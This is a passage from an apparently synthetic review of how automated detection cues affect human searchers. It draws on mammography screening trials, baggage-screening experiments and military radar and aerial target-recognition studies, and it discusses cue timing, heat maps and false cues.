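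It is harder to tell whether the softer wording helps. "Likely" narrowed the gap in misses, but a gap can also narrow because people ignore good advice. In one of the two experiments with that wording, people missed more cancers with a recall message than without one, which the researchers couldn't explain. Overall misses were lowest with the definite message, "Cancer present", shown only on suspicious images.

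False alarms didn't differ reliably among the four designs. None of the experiments included people who worked without messages, so the results can rank the designs but can't show whether any of them was better than no software.

### Alarms with more than two steps

Some mammography software reports the level of suspicion on a graded scale. The system in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* has four levels, from "no findings" to "high suspicion".

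The settings of Zhou's simulated baggage detector show what steps can add. At the middle quality level, the two-step version labels 62 of 100 bags "Safe", and 6 of them (10%) contain a forbidden item. The four-step version splits the same 62 bags into two groups:

| Message | Bags | Bags with a forbidden item |
|---|---|---|
| "Possible safe" | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| "Safe" | 42 | 2 (5%) |

A screener who understood the labels could spend more time on the 20 bags that are four times as likely to contain something.

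The students in Zhou's experiment didn't get this benefit. With detectors that were 70% or 80% reliable, their d' didn't differ significantly between the four-step and two-step versions. With the 90% reliable detector, it was 1.87 with four steps and about 2.8 with two. The software alone had a d' of 2.56, so students using the four-step version did worse than if they had always followed its cues.

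The extra steps can't have removed information, since anyone could treat "Warning" as "Danger" and "Possible safe" as "Safe". The students must have used the messages badly, unless the result was due to chance. Each reliability level had only six people, though each person used both versions.

The drop is also surprisingly large. At 90% reliability, only 16 of every 100 bags had one of the two middle messages. A fall in d' from 2.8 to 1.9 means roughly ten more errors per 100 bags if misses and false alarms rise together. Either the students got most of those 16 bags wrong, or the middle messages made them doubt the confident messages too. Zhou gives d' only for all messages combined, so we can't tell which happened or how many items people missed in bags labelled safe.

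In interviews, students with the least reliable detector said they preferred the four-step version because they wanted more information from it. Their d' scores give no evidence that it helped them.

### Heat maps of what influenced the model

The red tint in the restaurant photographs mapped target probability. Many heat maps in medical AI are instead saliency maps, which *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* defines as maps that highlight the regions associated with a model's prediction. Grad-CAM, a common method for making them, finds which of a neural network's internal feature maps most affected its score for a given class and combines them into a coarse picture.

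The regions that influence a score needn't be the target. If a truck detector has learned to use tyre tracks, the tracks may be the hottest part of the map. Software also often scales the colours to the strongest point in each image, so an image scored at 0.05 can have a spot as red as one scored at 0.95. An analyst who read such a map as showing target probability could be badly misled about the region scored 0.45.

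AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a test of Grad-CAM heat maps led by Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist in Milan. Six breast radiologists each read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. They worked first without AI, then with an AI recommendation similar to a BI-RADS category, then with both the recommendation and a heat map. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's categories by one step. Some recommendations appeared before the radiologist had made a decision and others afterwards.

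| When the altered category appeared | Radiologist misled, no heat map | Radiologist misled, heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Before the radiologist's decision | 36% (65 of 180) | 18% (32 of 180) |
| After a first reading | 34% (61 of 180) | 17% (31 of 180) |

In Pesapane's experiment, radiologists followed wrong AI advice about half as often when they also had a heat map. He told AuntMinnieEurope that a confident algorithm "can also make an error more persuasive", but he was talking about AI advice in general.

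The true effect may be smaller. After adjustment, the odds of following a wrong category that appeared first were 0.56 times as high with a heat map, which corresponds to a drop from 36% to about 24%. The heat maps also came in the last round, after the radiologists had read every case twice and perhaps become warier of the AI.

A more serious problem is that the errors were artificial. The researchers altered the category the model had given, and if they left its heat maps unchanged, the maps still matched the original category. A radiologist might notice the mismatch. When a model makes its own mistake, the same computation produces both the mistake and the map, so the map may well support the mistake. A cancer that the model overlooked would probably have no hot spot on it.

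The experiment is therefore weak evidence that heat maps reduce misses of uncued targets. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* found that researchers rarely test such explanations with readers, and warned that the explanations may only make a model's output more visually persuasive.

### How many unmarked targets can a better display recover?

In these experiments, changing the form of a cue affected misses more clearly than false alarms. The tint and the squares produced similar numbers of false alarms, and the four message designs also produced similar numbers to one another. The tint has the best evidence for reducing misses of targets below the threshold, followed by leaving unsuspicious images blank. There is no such evidence yet for stepped alarms, numerical scores or saliency maps. Located cues mainly help with the targets they mark.

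The vehicle example from the beginning gives an idea of how much a graded display could recover. Suppose the display also adds a faint tint to images that score up to half a standard deviation below the threshold. The bell curves then give these numbers:

| Images without a box | Vehicles | Empty images | Chance of a vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint tint | 2.2 | 115 | 1.9% |
| No tint | 1.8 | 767 | 0.23% |
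| All, if the display has boxes only | 4 | 882 | 0.45% |

An image with a faint tint is about as likely to contain a vehicle as an image the detector has never seen, so the analyst should judge it as if there were no detector. The perfect reasoner from the earlier calculation would find only slightly more of the four unmarked vehicles with this display than with boxes alone (about 2.3 versus 2.0), for about the same number of false alarms. The calculation leaves out the help a tint gives in finding the right spot within an image, which probably accounts for much of the tint's benefit in the restaurant search.

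It also shows a possible drawback. When the display has only boxes, the perfect reasoner finds about half of the vehicles in unmarked images. Images with no tint are less likely to contain a vehicle, so the reasoner demands more evidence and finds only 39% of the vehicles in them. A missile launcher that an aircraft detector scores near zero would be in an untinted image. Kneusel and Mozer combined the results for all restaurants scored below 0.5, so better detection of those scored 0.4 could have hidden worse detection of those scored 0.02.

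## Does it matter when the cue appears?

A detector can deliver its output at different moments in an analyst's work. In most of the experiments described so far, cues were on the screen while people searched. Software can also sort the images before anyone opens them, answer when an analyst asks about a particular spot, or show its marks only after the analyst has given a verdict. Each arrangement loses targets in a different way:

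| When the software acts | What the analyst does | How a target gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Before the search | Opens only the selected images, or gives them more attention | It is in an image that the software ranked low |
| During the search | Searches with the marks on screen | It has no mark, and the analyst overlooks or dismisses it |
| On request | Clicks on a suspicious spot to see whether the software marked it | The analyst never suspects it, or asks and gets no mark |
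| After a first verdict | Searches alone, then checks the marks | The analyst searches less carefully because a check will follow, or rejects a correct mark |

Screening programmes often combine two or more of these.

### The ceiling on sorting

If an analyst opens only the images that a detector selects,

hit rate = detector's hit rate × share of selected targets that the analyst confirms

An analyst who sees only what the detector selected can't find more targets than it selected. If the detector finds 80% of vehicles and the analyst confirms 95% of those, the hit rate is 0.8 × 0.95 = 76%. Having more analysts review the same images can't raise it above 80%. The same limit applies to airport screening in which staff review only alarms, and to any military review queue that contains only machine detections.

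In the earlier vehicle example, the analyst would open 114 images instead of 1,000 and find 15 of the 20 vehicles, as many as without a detector. Lowering the threshold until the detector selects 18 vehicles would mean opening 214 images and finding 17, as many as with cues on all 1,000 images, with about a fifth of the work. Sorting should also weaken the low-prevalence effect, because vehicles are in 14% of the 114 selected images but only 2% of the full set.

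The drawback is that nobody sees what the detector missed. With the original threshold, nobody opens 886 of the images, and four of those contain a vehicle. A supervisor who opened 100 of the 886 at random would have a 62% chance of finding no vehicles. If the detector can't recognise missile launchers, a lower threshold may not help either.

### The American experience with second looks

Showing marks after an unaided search avoids this ceiling. The US Food and Drug Administration required radiologists to use older CAD this way. If radiologists searched as well as before and never withdrew a finding, the marks could only add to the cancers they found.

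Results in clinics were disappointing. Fenton, Taplin and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, compared readings at seven American clinics before and after they adopted CAD:

| Measure | Before CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Women recalled | 10.1% | 13.2% |

The rise in sensitivity could be due to chance, but the fall in specificity was too large for that. Under the bell-curve model, d' was 2.15 before CAD and 2.13 with it. The radiologists had apparently become more willing to recall women, without getting better at telling cancers from healthy tissue.

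*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) covers a later period, when clinics had switched from film to digital images. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without it, so the recall rate was about 9% either way. Among 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and others without, sensitivity was lower with it (83.3% compared with 89.6%). The mammograms were not assigned at random, so the ones read with CAD may have been harder. But Lehman and colleagues found no sign of a benefit from the software, which they estimated was costing over $400 million a year.

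### Does expecting a check weaken the first search?

One possible reason for these results is that radiologists search less carefully when they know marks will follow. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019), in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, tested this with 52 people who were not radiologists. Each searched 100 artificial images for clusters of tiny calcium specks, both with marks that appeared after a first search and with no marks.

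Before the marks appeared, people covered less of the image than they did when no marks were coming. The drop was consistent across people. They later found more of the marked targets than they had without CAD, while their hit rate on the unmarked targets didn't change significantly.

People looked at less, but the experiment found no clear harm from it. They may have skipped areas where they would have found nothing anyway, or the loss may have been too small to detect. The sessions were also short, and a radiologist who has relied on the check for years might be even less thorough in the first search.

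The vehicle example suggests how a weaker first search could go unnoticed. Suppose the analyst first finds a share *f* of all vehicles, marked or not, and then accepts three-quarters of the correct marks on vehicles missed the first time. The detector marks 16 of the 20 vehicles, so

vehicles found = 20*f* + 0.75 × 16 × (1 − *f*) = 12 + 8*f*

An analyst who searches as well with a detector as without one (*f* = 75%) finds 18 vehicles. If *f* drops to 50%, the total is 16, one more than the 15 found without a detector, but the analyst finds two of the four unmarked vehicles instead of three. A unit that counted only the total would think the arrangement was working well.

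### Boxes at the start or afterwards

Two experiments with students at the University of Warwick compared cue timings in searches for rare cancers. A tenth of the mammograms had a cancer pasted into them. The red boxes were correct, misplaced or missing in the same proportions as in the rare-cancer searches described earlier.

In one experiment, 20 students saw the boxes from the start in one session and only after a first answer in another. They missed 29% of the cancers with boxes from the start and 21% with boxes afterwards, and false alarms didn't differ significantly. The benefit came from cancers where the box was in the wrong place. When the box was on the cancer, showing it later raised misses from 6% to 11%, perhaps because people stuck to their first answer. When there was no box, the timing made no significant difference.

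That benefit may not reflect real detection. The students answered only yes or no, so a yes counted as a hit even if they were looking at the wrong spot. The second look took about half a second, compared with 1.3 seconds for the first, which left little time to find a cancer outside the box. Some students probably changed their answer to yes because of the misplaced box.

In the other experiment, 20 students could choose whether to see the boxes after giving a first answer. They asked to see the boxes on only 34% of the images. Misses were higher than when the boxes appeared from the start (32% compared with 26%) and false alarms were lower (17% compared with 30%), with no overall change in d'. The researchers discarded 14% of the answers, mostly because students had responded within a fifth of a second, so some students may not have been trying very hard.

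### Marks only where the reader asks

Other systems let people check one spot at a time. A radiologist who is unsure about a shadow clicks on it, and a mark appears if the software has one there. False marks elsewhere stay hidden, so they can't distract the radiologist. This design is meant to help radiologists judge a suspicious spot, since it can't draw their attention to a cancer they haven't noticed.

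*Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* tested such a system with four screening radiologists and five other people with some skill in reading mammograms. They read 120 cases, including 40 cancers that radiologists had missed at the original screening. At false-alarm rates of up to 10%, they correctly located an average of 25.1% of the cancers without the software and 34.8% with it. Reading took about 85 seconds per case either way.

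Most of the gain went to the five non-radiologists, who improved from 25% to 39%. The radiologists improved from 25% to 29%, and one of them got worse. The researchers also calculated a weighted average of each reader's scores and the software's. This would have brought the radiologists to 33%, slightly better than they did by consulting the software themselves, though four readers are too few to rely on that difference.

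Readers missed few cancers by failing to click on them. Of the 41 correctly marked regions, there were five that the average reader neither clicked on nor reported. Readers had evidently noticed most of these cancers or looked at them closely enough to click. But they knew that about a third of the cases had cancer, so they had reason to click on anything odd. They might click less often in normal screening.

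Results with untrained people are mixed. *Suspicious minds* (Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman, 2020) found no benefit from the software when just over 40 people searched for calcium specks. They located 67% of the targets without it and 66% with it. The typical person asked about only 15 of the 36 marked targets. People accepted 93% of the correct marks they uncovered, but also 71% of the false ones.

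The typical person also clicked on more than 100 spots where the software had no mark, and reported a target at only about 1% of them. This was usually right, because most of those spots were empty. But someone who suspected an unmarked target and asked the software about it would probably have dropped the suspicion. Marks shown on request could therefore do the same harm as a missing box.

An earlier letter search had a better result. According to AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography*, Trafton Drew and colleagues had 31 students look for Ts and revealed the software's finding only after a student selected a region. This helped slightly when a tenth of the images had a target but not when half did, and it caused no extra misses when the software overlooked a target. A separate group of 30 students who used ordinary marks missed many more of the targets that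 the software had overlooked, especially when targets were rare.

The results may differ because of how often people use the software. Drew's students earned points for good performance, which gave them a reason to use it. An analyst under time pressure may not bother, particularly after several clicks that reveal nothing.

### The Swedish trial

The largest randomised test of newer software is the trial of about 106,000 women mentioned earlier, which researchers call MASAI. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe how it combined sorting with marks after an unaided reading. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. The score determined what happened next:

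| Risk score | Share of examinations | Radiologists who read it | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | About 70% | One | None |
| 8 or 9 | About 20% | One | Hidden until the end of the reading |
| 10 | About 10% | Two | Hidden until the end of the reading |

Radiologists saw the risk score from the start and had instructions to recall every woman in the top 1% of scores unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

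Screening detected 338 cancers among 53,043 women in the AI group (6.4 per 1,000) and 262 among 52,872 in the other group (5.0 per 1,000), so the detection rate was 29% higher with AI. The AI group had only 83 more recalls, and the 76 additional cancers account for nearly all of them. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group.

The trial compared two complete procedures, so it can't show how much each part contributed. Sorting explains the saving in work, because it removed the second reader from about 90% of examinations. Removing that reader should, if anything, lower detection, so the extra cancers found must be due to the risk scores, the marks, the recall instruction or closer attention to high-risk examinations. The second reader may have helped at a score of 10, but those women would have had two readers in the other group as well.

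The scores could have affected the search before any marks appeared. In a second experiment by Du-Crow and colleagues, people who saw an overall score for each image spent more time on high-scoring images and less on low-scoring ones, and raised more false alarms when the score was high. Radiologists in the Swedish trial may have read low-risk mammograms faster for the same reason, and a cancer in one of those mammograms had neither a mark nor a second reader.

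Studies that changed other parts of the procedure provide some evidence. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reviews a Korean study in which one radiologist read each mammogram, with or without AI support. Cancer detection was 5.70 per 1,000 with support and 5.01 without. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, replacing one of two radiologists with AI raised detection by about 4%, which was enough to show that the replacement was no worse. These results suggest that AI support for a single reader can find more cancers without any sorting. However, the software, countries and designs differed, and the review advises against combining the results because the studies addressed different questions.

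ScreenTrustCAD also tested AI as a third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the two radiologists didn't see the AI's results, and that examinations above a set risk score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had selected them. Since the radiologists read without AI marks, a missing mark couldn't influence them at that stage.

### Why interval cancers are the best count of misses

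Missed cancers are harder to count in a screening programme than in a test set, where researchers know which mammograms show a cancer. A cancer missed in screening stays unknown until it is found some other way. The detection rate includes only the cancers that radiologists find, and it can also rise because they find slow-growing cancers that would never have harmed anyone.

Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years if no further round is due. Counting them measures misses without relying on the radiologist or software that made them. In The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*, a Bloomberg report, trial leader Kristina Lång says they also substitute for breast cancer deaths, which take much longer to count.

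Some interval cancers weren't visible at screening and grew quickly afterwards. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) had two radiologists review the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers and sort them into true negatives, those with minimal signs, and those with a cancer that the first readers had missed. In a randomised trial, the two groups should have about the same number of cancers that weren't visible at screening, so a difference in total interval cancers still reflects a difference in misses.

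*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the interval-cancer rates mentioned earlier, 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. NDTV's *AI-Supported Mammography More Effective Than Standard Screenings For Breast Cancer* gives the counts as 82 and 93, and calls the difference a 12% reduction. But the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the trial doesn't show that AI reduced interval cancers. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and narrowly did. If half of the interval cancers were invisible at screening, an 18% increase in the total would mean a 36% increase in visible cancers that were missed.

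Sensitivity, the share of cancers found at screening, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, a statistically significant difference. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The rise in sensitivity is less impressive than it looks, because the AI group had 76 more cancers detected but only 11 fewer interval cancers. If all 76 would otherwise have surfaced within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by about 76. Most of the extra cancers would probably have surfaced later or not at all, so finding them raised sensitivity without preventing an interval cancer.

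A rough correction is to assume that cancers that would surface within two years were equally common in both groups, which gives about 356 in the AI group. With 82 of those missed, sensitivity would be 77%, a gain of 3 percentage points instead of 7. Finding the other cancers early may still benefit some women, but it doesn't fix a miss in the same sense.

These results are good evidence that the whole procedure misses at most slightly more cancers than two radiologists without AI. They don't show what happened to cancers in low-risk examinations. The Straits Times also notes that the trial used one AI system, one type of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists.

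An imagery unit could count its misses in a similar way. It would need later evidence, such as a ground report or a clearer image, that a vehicle was present in an image analysts had judged empty.

### A tag before reading and an alert afterwards

The German PRAIM study shows the separate parts more clearly. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women. Two radiologists read each examination, and each chose whether to use the AI. The AI group consisted of the 260,739 examinations in which at least one radiologist used it.

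The software tagged more than half of the examinations as normal in the worklist, before the radiologist opened them. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed an alert with the suspicious area marked, but only if the radiologist had judged the examination to be clear.

After adjusting for differences between the groups, Eisemann and colleagues estimate detection rates of 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, and slightly fewer recalls with AI. The adjustment matters a lot because radiologists didn't choose at random which examinations to read with AI. Some used the AI software to read the examinations tagged as normal, then switched to other software for the rest.

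Alerts appeared on 2,233 examinations. Radiologists changed their verdict on 1,077 of these, and 204 of the women turned out to have cancer. That is 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, most of the estimated difference of 1.0 per 1,000. Each examination had a second reader who might have caught some of these cancers, so Eisemann and colleagues' statement that they would otherwise have been missed is probably too strong.

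These alerts were much rarer than older CAD marks and more often right. One appeared for every 117 examinations, and 9% of them led to a cancer diagnosis. Older software made about two marks per woman, so if 5 women in 1,000 have cancer, only about 0.2% of its marks could be right. This may partly explain why a check after the reading seems to work better now than it did in the American clinics.

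The normal tags allow a rough test of harm, because the software also rated the control group's examinations without showing the result:

| Examinations that the software rated normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Recalls per 1,000 | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

At the control group's rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36 cancers, 16 more than they did. The tag may have led them to miss some. They spent a median of 16 seconds reading tagged examinations and 30 seconds reading those with neither a tag nor an alert, though the tagged ones were probably easier too. The numbers of cancers are small enough that the difference between the groups could be due to chance, and it could also be due to the radiologists' choices. Recalls were no lower in the AI group, so there is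 no sign that the tag made radiologists stricter about whom to recall.

Even if the tags caused 16 misses, the alerts probably found many more cancers than that. The balance would be less favorable for a detector that missed more of what people can find.

The study also shows how much work sorting could save. Of the 2,881 cancers found across the two groups, only 45 were in examinations that the software rated normal. If radiologists had not read those examinations, they would have missed 1.6% of these cancers and avoided 57% of the work. Eisemann and colleagues estimate that detection would have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, instead of 17.6%, and that recalls would have been 15% lower.

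That ceiling is based only on cancers found at screening. The 2,881 don't include cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed, and the results so far don't include interval cancers. If the software tagged many of those as normal, the true ceiling is lower.

### Checking the report after the radiologist has signed

The latest point for a check is after the radiologist has signed the report. The European Society of Radiology's *AI-assisted double reading system able to identify missed findings on chest radiographs* describes a test on 25,104 chest X-rays from two institutions. One program analysed each X-ray, another extracted the findings from the written report, and the system flagged any disagreement.

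An external radiologist reviewed the flagged cases and confirmed a clinically relevant miss in 0.1% of the X-rays, or about 25. The missed findings were mostly lung nodules, collapsed lungs and areas of lung filled with fluid or other material. Laurens Topff, one of the researchers, acknowledges that the system flagged a considerable number of disagreements, all of which needed review. The 0.1% also excludes any misses by the radiologists that the software failed to detect.

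Marks can't distract a radiologist who has already signed the report. Knowing that a check will follow could still weaken the original search. It reduced coverage in the calcium-speck experiment, and this test had no comparison that would show whether the same thing happened. A late check also has to come soon enough for someone to act on it. A hospital can call a patient back about a nodule the next day, but a truck seen in a satellite image may have driven away by then.

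## What have experiments with aerial and radar imagery found?

An overhead scene is much larger, relative to its targets, than a mammogram or a baggage X-ray. *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997) used radar pictures in which a 13-metre missile launcher covers about 10 pixels. Each picture is 480 pixels wide and shows about 600 metres of ground from side to side. Covering an area of 60 by 60 kilometres would take about 10,000 pictures.

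The target's owner also tries to hide it. A missile launcher can drive away within three to five minutes of firing. After the 1991 Gulf War, there was no evidence that aircraft had destroyed any Iraqi mobile Scud launchers, so crews who thought they had found one may never have learned whether they were right. And an analyst often looks for several kinds of target at once, while the detector may be able to detect only some of them.

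Large scenes also make false alarms hard to express as a rate. A radiologist screening mammograms can wrongly recall each healthy woman only once, but nobody can count the rocks and bushes in a stretch of countryside that might pass for a tank. Turner (1995), in *Quantifying Human Performance of a Dynamic Military Target Detection Task*, explains that people who test military detectors therefore count false alarms and plot the hit rate against that count. In the study, twelve people watched infrared video from low-flying aircraft, and a measure taken from such plots correlated closely with d'.

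### What people find without cues

Untrained people miss many objects even in clear satellite photographs. In an online experiment, 417 people saw a sample picture of an object, such as a plane, a ship or a swimming pool, and looked for every object of that type. They found 68% of the objects, and 34% of the things they marked were something else. Smaller objects were harder to find. People spent a median of eight seconds on each photograph, so analysts with training and more time would probably do better.

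Turner found that people detected fewer vehicles at longer range, and that humid air made the decline steeper. In a 1993 trial on an F-16 fighter, an automatic recogniser seemed to do best at the long ranges where people did worst, though this was an impression and was not measured. If that impression is right, people and detectors may miss different targets in infrared images, so cues could help more than they do in mammography, where people and detectors tend to miss the same cancers.

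Watching several scenes at once can increase false alarms without lowering the hit rate. In *Target Acquisition Involving Multiple Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2009), Carretta, Patzek and colleagues had 24 employees of an Air Force base watch one, two or four drone videos at a time, without cues. The participants found about 75% of the targets in every condition, but the average number of false alarms rose from 1.4 with one video to 4.8 with four. Four videos show about four times as many objects that people could mistake for targets, so the increase doesn't mean the participants had become less strict about what they called a target.

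Vehicles similar to the target don't always cause confusion. In *Effects of TEL Confusers on Operator Target Acquisition Performance with SAR Imagery* (See, Schneider and Kuperman, 1998), ten operators looked for a missile launcher in 1,560 simulated radar images. Adding up to four cargo trucks to an image didn't change hits or false alarms, though operators answered more slowly when there were two or three. The trucks may have looked too different from the launcher on radar to be confusing.

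### Missile launchers in radar images

In their 1997 experiment, See, Davis and Kuperman tested cues on real images from synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes collected along an aircraft's path into a detailed picture of the ground. Vehicles appear as bright spots in these images, as do some trees. Each image showed a Scud launcher, a large truck and a communications van, usually parked within 50 metres of one another.

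The 12 participants were volunteers from an Air Force base. None had used radar operationally, though nine had taken part in earlier experiments with such images. They clicked on the launcher in 180 images with cues and in the same 180 without them. Half the participants saw the cued images first. The cues were four white boxes around the spots that a detection algorithm scored highest. In two-thirds of the images, one of the boxes was on the launcher. In the rest, all four were on background clutter.

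People chose the right spot 79% of the time both with and without cues. They took an average of 5.5 seconds to find the launcher with cues and 5.4 seconds without. Only their confidence rose with cues, from 4.1 to 4.4 on a six-point scale.

See and colleagues then divided the images by what the boxes marked:

| Launchers correctly located | Open ground | Edge of a wood | Scattered trees | All sites |
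|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cues, all images | 95% | 80% | 63% | 79% |
| Boxes on clutter only | 100% | 61% | 51% | 71% |
| Boxes on launcher and truck | 95% | 91% | 53% | 80% |
| Boxes on all three vehicles | 86% | 96% | 82% | 88% |
| With cues, all images | 94% | 83% | 62% | 79% |

When all the boxes were wrong, people located 71% of the launchers and took 8.3 seconds. See and colleagues conclude that wrong cues are worse than no cues. But the 79% for unaided search covers all the images, and the ones where the detector failed were probably harder for people too. Everyone also saw those images without boxes, but See and colleagues don't report those results separately.

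At each of the three sites, the hit rate with cues was within three points of the rate without them, which puts some limit on the overall harm. If wrong boxes made people miss launchers, correct ones must have offset those misses almost exactly at every site. A simpler explanation is that the boxes had little effect on accuracy. But the boxes could still have caused misses, because twice as many launchers were marked as unmarked. A gain of 5 points on the marked launchers would be enough to cancel a loss of 10 points on the others.

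The differences between sites also suggest that the particular images mattered a lot. On open ground, people did best when the boxes were wrong and worst when all three vehicles had boxes. The 180 trials used fewer than 100 different scenes, so some of these percentages may depend on a few images that people saw more than once.

Among scattered trees, people chose the launcher 53% of the time when it and the truck both had a box, compared with 82% when the van had one too. See and colleagues suggest that people trust a detector more when it marks vehicles instead of clutter. A more direct explanation may be that three boxes close together showed people where the target group was, since the instructions said that three bright spots close together were a good sign of it. A box on the wrong vehicle could therefore help people find the right one, even though it counts as a false cue.

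See and colleagues regard the rise in confidence as a benefit, since operators have to keep making decisions when a scene is difficult. But confidence rose most in scenes with scattered trees, from 3.1 to 3.8, while accuracy there went from 63% to 62%. A commander who receives a report marked "fairly confident" takes that as evidence that the report is right, so the commander is worse informed if cues raise confidence without improving accuracy.

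Every image contained exactly one launcher, and participants knew it. So the experiment has no false-alarm rate, and it can't show whether a missing box would lead someone to report that an image is empty.

### How many false cues are too many?

See and colleagues also summarise earlier military experiments. In one with radar images, by Jauer and colleagues in 1986, the number of false cues made a large difference:

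| Cues | Targets correctly designated |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| Automatic, three false cues per image | 67% |
| Automatic, one false cue per image | 90% |
| Automatic, no false cues | 93% |

Fulkerson (1980) had people search radar images for missile sites, depots, convoys and armoured battalions. The cues always marked the true target, along with one, four or eight other places. Cues made people significantly faster and more accurate only when there was just one false cue. But the results with four false cues weren't significantly different from those with one, so the experiment doesn't show exactly where the benefit ends.

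See and colleagues conclude from these and similar results that cues help when the detector marks at least 70% of targets and adds no more than four false cues per image. These thresholds are a rough guide at best, because the experiments used different tasks. Fulkerson's detector never missed a target, so his results show how false cues reduce the benefit for marked targets but provide no evidence about unmarked ones.

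The acceptable number of false cues also depends on how common targets are. Entin, Entin and Serfaty (1996) showed people black silhouettes on a distorted background. One version of the aid marked 90% of the targets and 10% of the other objects, and a poorer version marked 90% and 40%. People did better with either version than without an aid. But about half of the objects were targets, so 69% of even the poorer version's marks were correct. That percentage would be far lower if targets were rare.

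In that experiment, people could ask the aid what a marked object most resembled. Listing the three closest matches gave the best results of the three versions tested when the aid was more accurate, but the worst when it was less accurate. In a 1997 follow-up, the aid offered the closest match and a confidence rating. People were again more accurate with the aid, but they took about 25% longer to decide, perhaps because asking for the extra information took time.

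Cues also seem to save little time on infrared images of ships. Kibbe and Weisgerber (1991) gave people between two and eight seconds to identify a ship as one of seven types, with an aid whose suggestions were right 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. Only the 70% and 90% aids improved accuracy significantly. Even the 90% aid saved 0.3 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance.

People's preferences are a poor guide to what helps them. Fulkerson's participants said that more than four false cues distracted them but too few made them uneasy. They were most comfortable with a moderate number, but they clearly did better than without cues only when there was one false cue.

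### Army aviators with a detector that missed up to 40% of targets

*Aided Targeting System Simulation Evaluation* (De Maio and Becker, 1994) tested 12 Apache helicopter aviators in a simulator. Each scene held 0, 6, 10 or 14 military vehicles among rocks, dead trees, cows and wrecks. The helicopter rose from behind cover, and the aviator had to list the targets.

Without a detector, the aviator steered an infrared camera across the area and built the list while the helicopter stayed in view of the enemy. With a detector, the camera scanned the area automatically, and the helicopter could go back behind cover while the aviator reviewed the recorded images. De Maio and Becker simulated two sensor systems, each with a strict and a lax threshold:

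| Sensors and threshold | Targets marked | False cues per scan | Share of cues correct, with 10 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared and radar, strict | 60% | 0.6 | 91% |
| Infrared and radar, lax | 90% | 4.5 | 67% |
| Infrared only, strict | 60% | 3.6 | 63% |
| Infrared only, lax | 90% | 19.8 | 31% |

The helicopter was exposed for an average of 258 seconds without a detector and 37 to 61 seconds with one. That reduction could save a crew's life, but most of it came from recording the scene and viewing it from safety, which the aviators could have done without cues. The total time to complete the list is a better test of whether cues speed up a search. It was about 20%, or 50 seconds, shorter with the combined sensors and no shorter with infrared alone.

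False cues explain much of that difference. Aviators could quickly accept or reject the 18 highest-ranked detections, which appeared as small pictures in groups of six. They had to find any others by stepping through 92 overlapping camera frames. With 10 targets, the infrared-only detector with the lax threshold produced about 29 detections, so aviators had to find about 11 of them the slower way, and some of those were real targets.

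The aviators missed only 42 of 3,095 targets (1.4%). The miss rate was about the same with and without a detector, even though the detectors left a quarter of the targets unmarked on average. The aviators found nearly all of those themselves. After reviewing the cues, they searched around the main group of vehicles for others, and they had no time limit. The vehicles also stood in realistic formations and showed up well in infrared, so an unmarked tank was often easy to see near a marked one.

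But aviators did seem slightly more likely to miss a target that a detector had left unmarked than a target they searched for without a detector. More than half of the targets they missed with a detector had never appeared on their screens, because the detector hadn't marked them and the aviator hadn't opened the right frame. If misses were evenly spread over the systems, these were between 17 and 34 of about 620 unmarked targets, or 3% to 5%. The simulator chose which targets to mark largely at random, so the 1.4% missed without a detector is a reasonable baseline. The difference is perhaps a dozen or two vehicles, too few to say much about the size of the effect.

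These misses were search errors. In the sample searches that De Maio and Becker describe, aviators with a detector viewed between 48 and just over 100 square degrees of the scene, out of an assigned area of 270. Without one, they viewed between 150 and more than 400, as some searched outside the assigned area. Those with a detector therefore never saw the outlying vehicles that the detector had missed.

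De Maio and Becker blame the slow controls for this rather than overtrust. Stepping through 92 frames was tedious, so aviators stopped after checking a small area around the main group. Lowering the detector's threshold reduced the number of targets that never appeared on screen, but made the task take much longer. De Maio and Becker recommend improving the controls before adjusting the threshold. An analyst who can pan quickly across the unmarked part of a scene may search more of it, however much they trust the detector.

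The aviators missed so few targets overall that the experiment could show little about whether the cues helped or harmed detection. Camouflaged vehicles would have made the test harder. A deadline for completing the list would have too, because the aviators found most of the unmarked targets by spending extra time.

### Cued targets and more important ones

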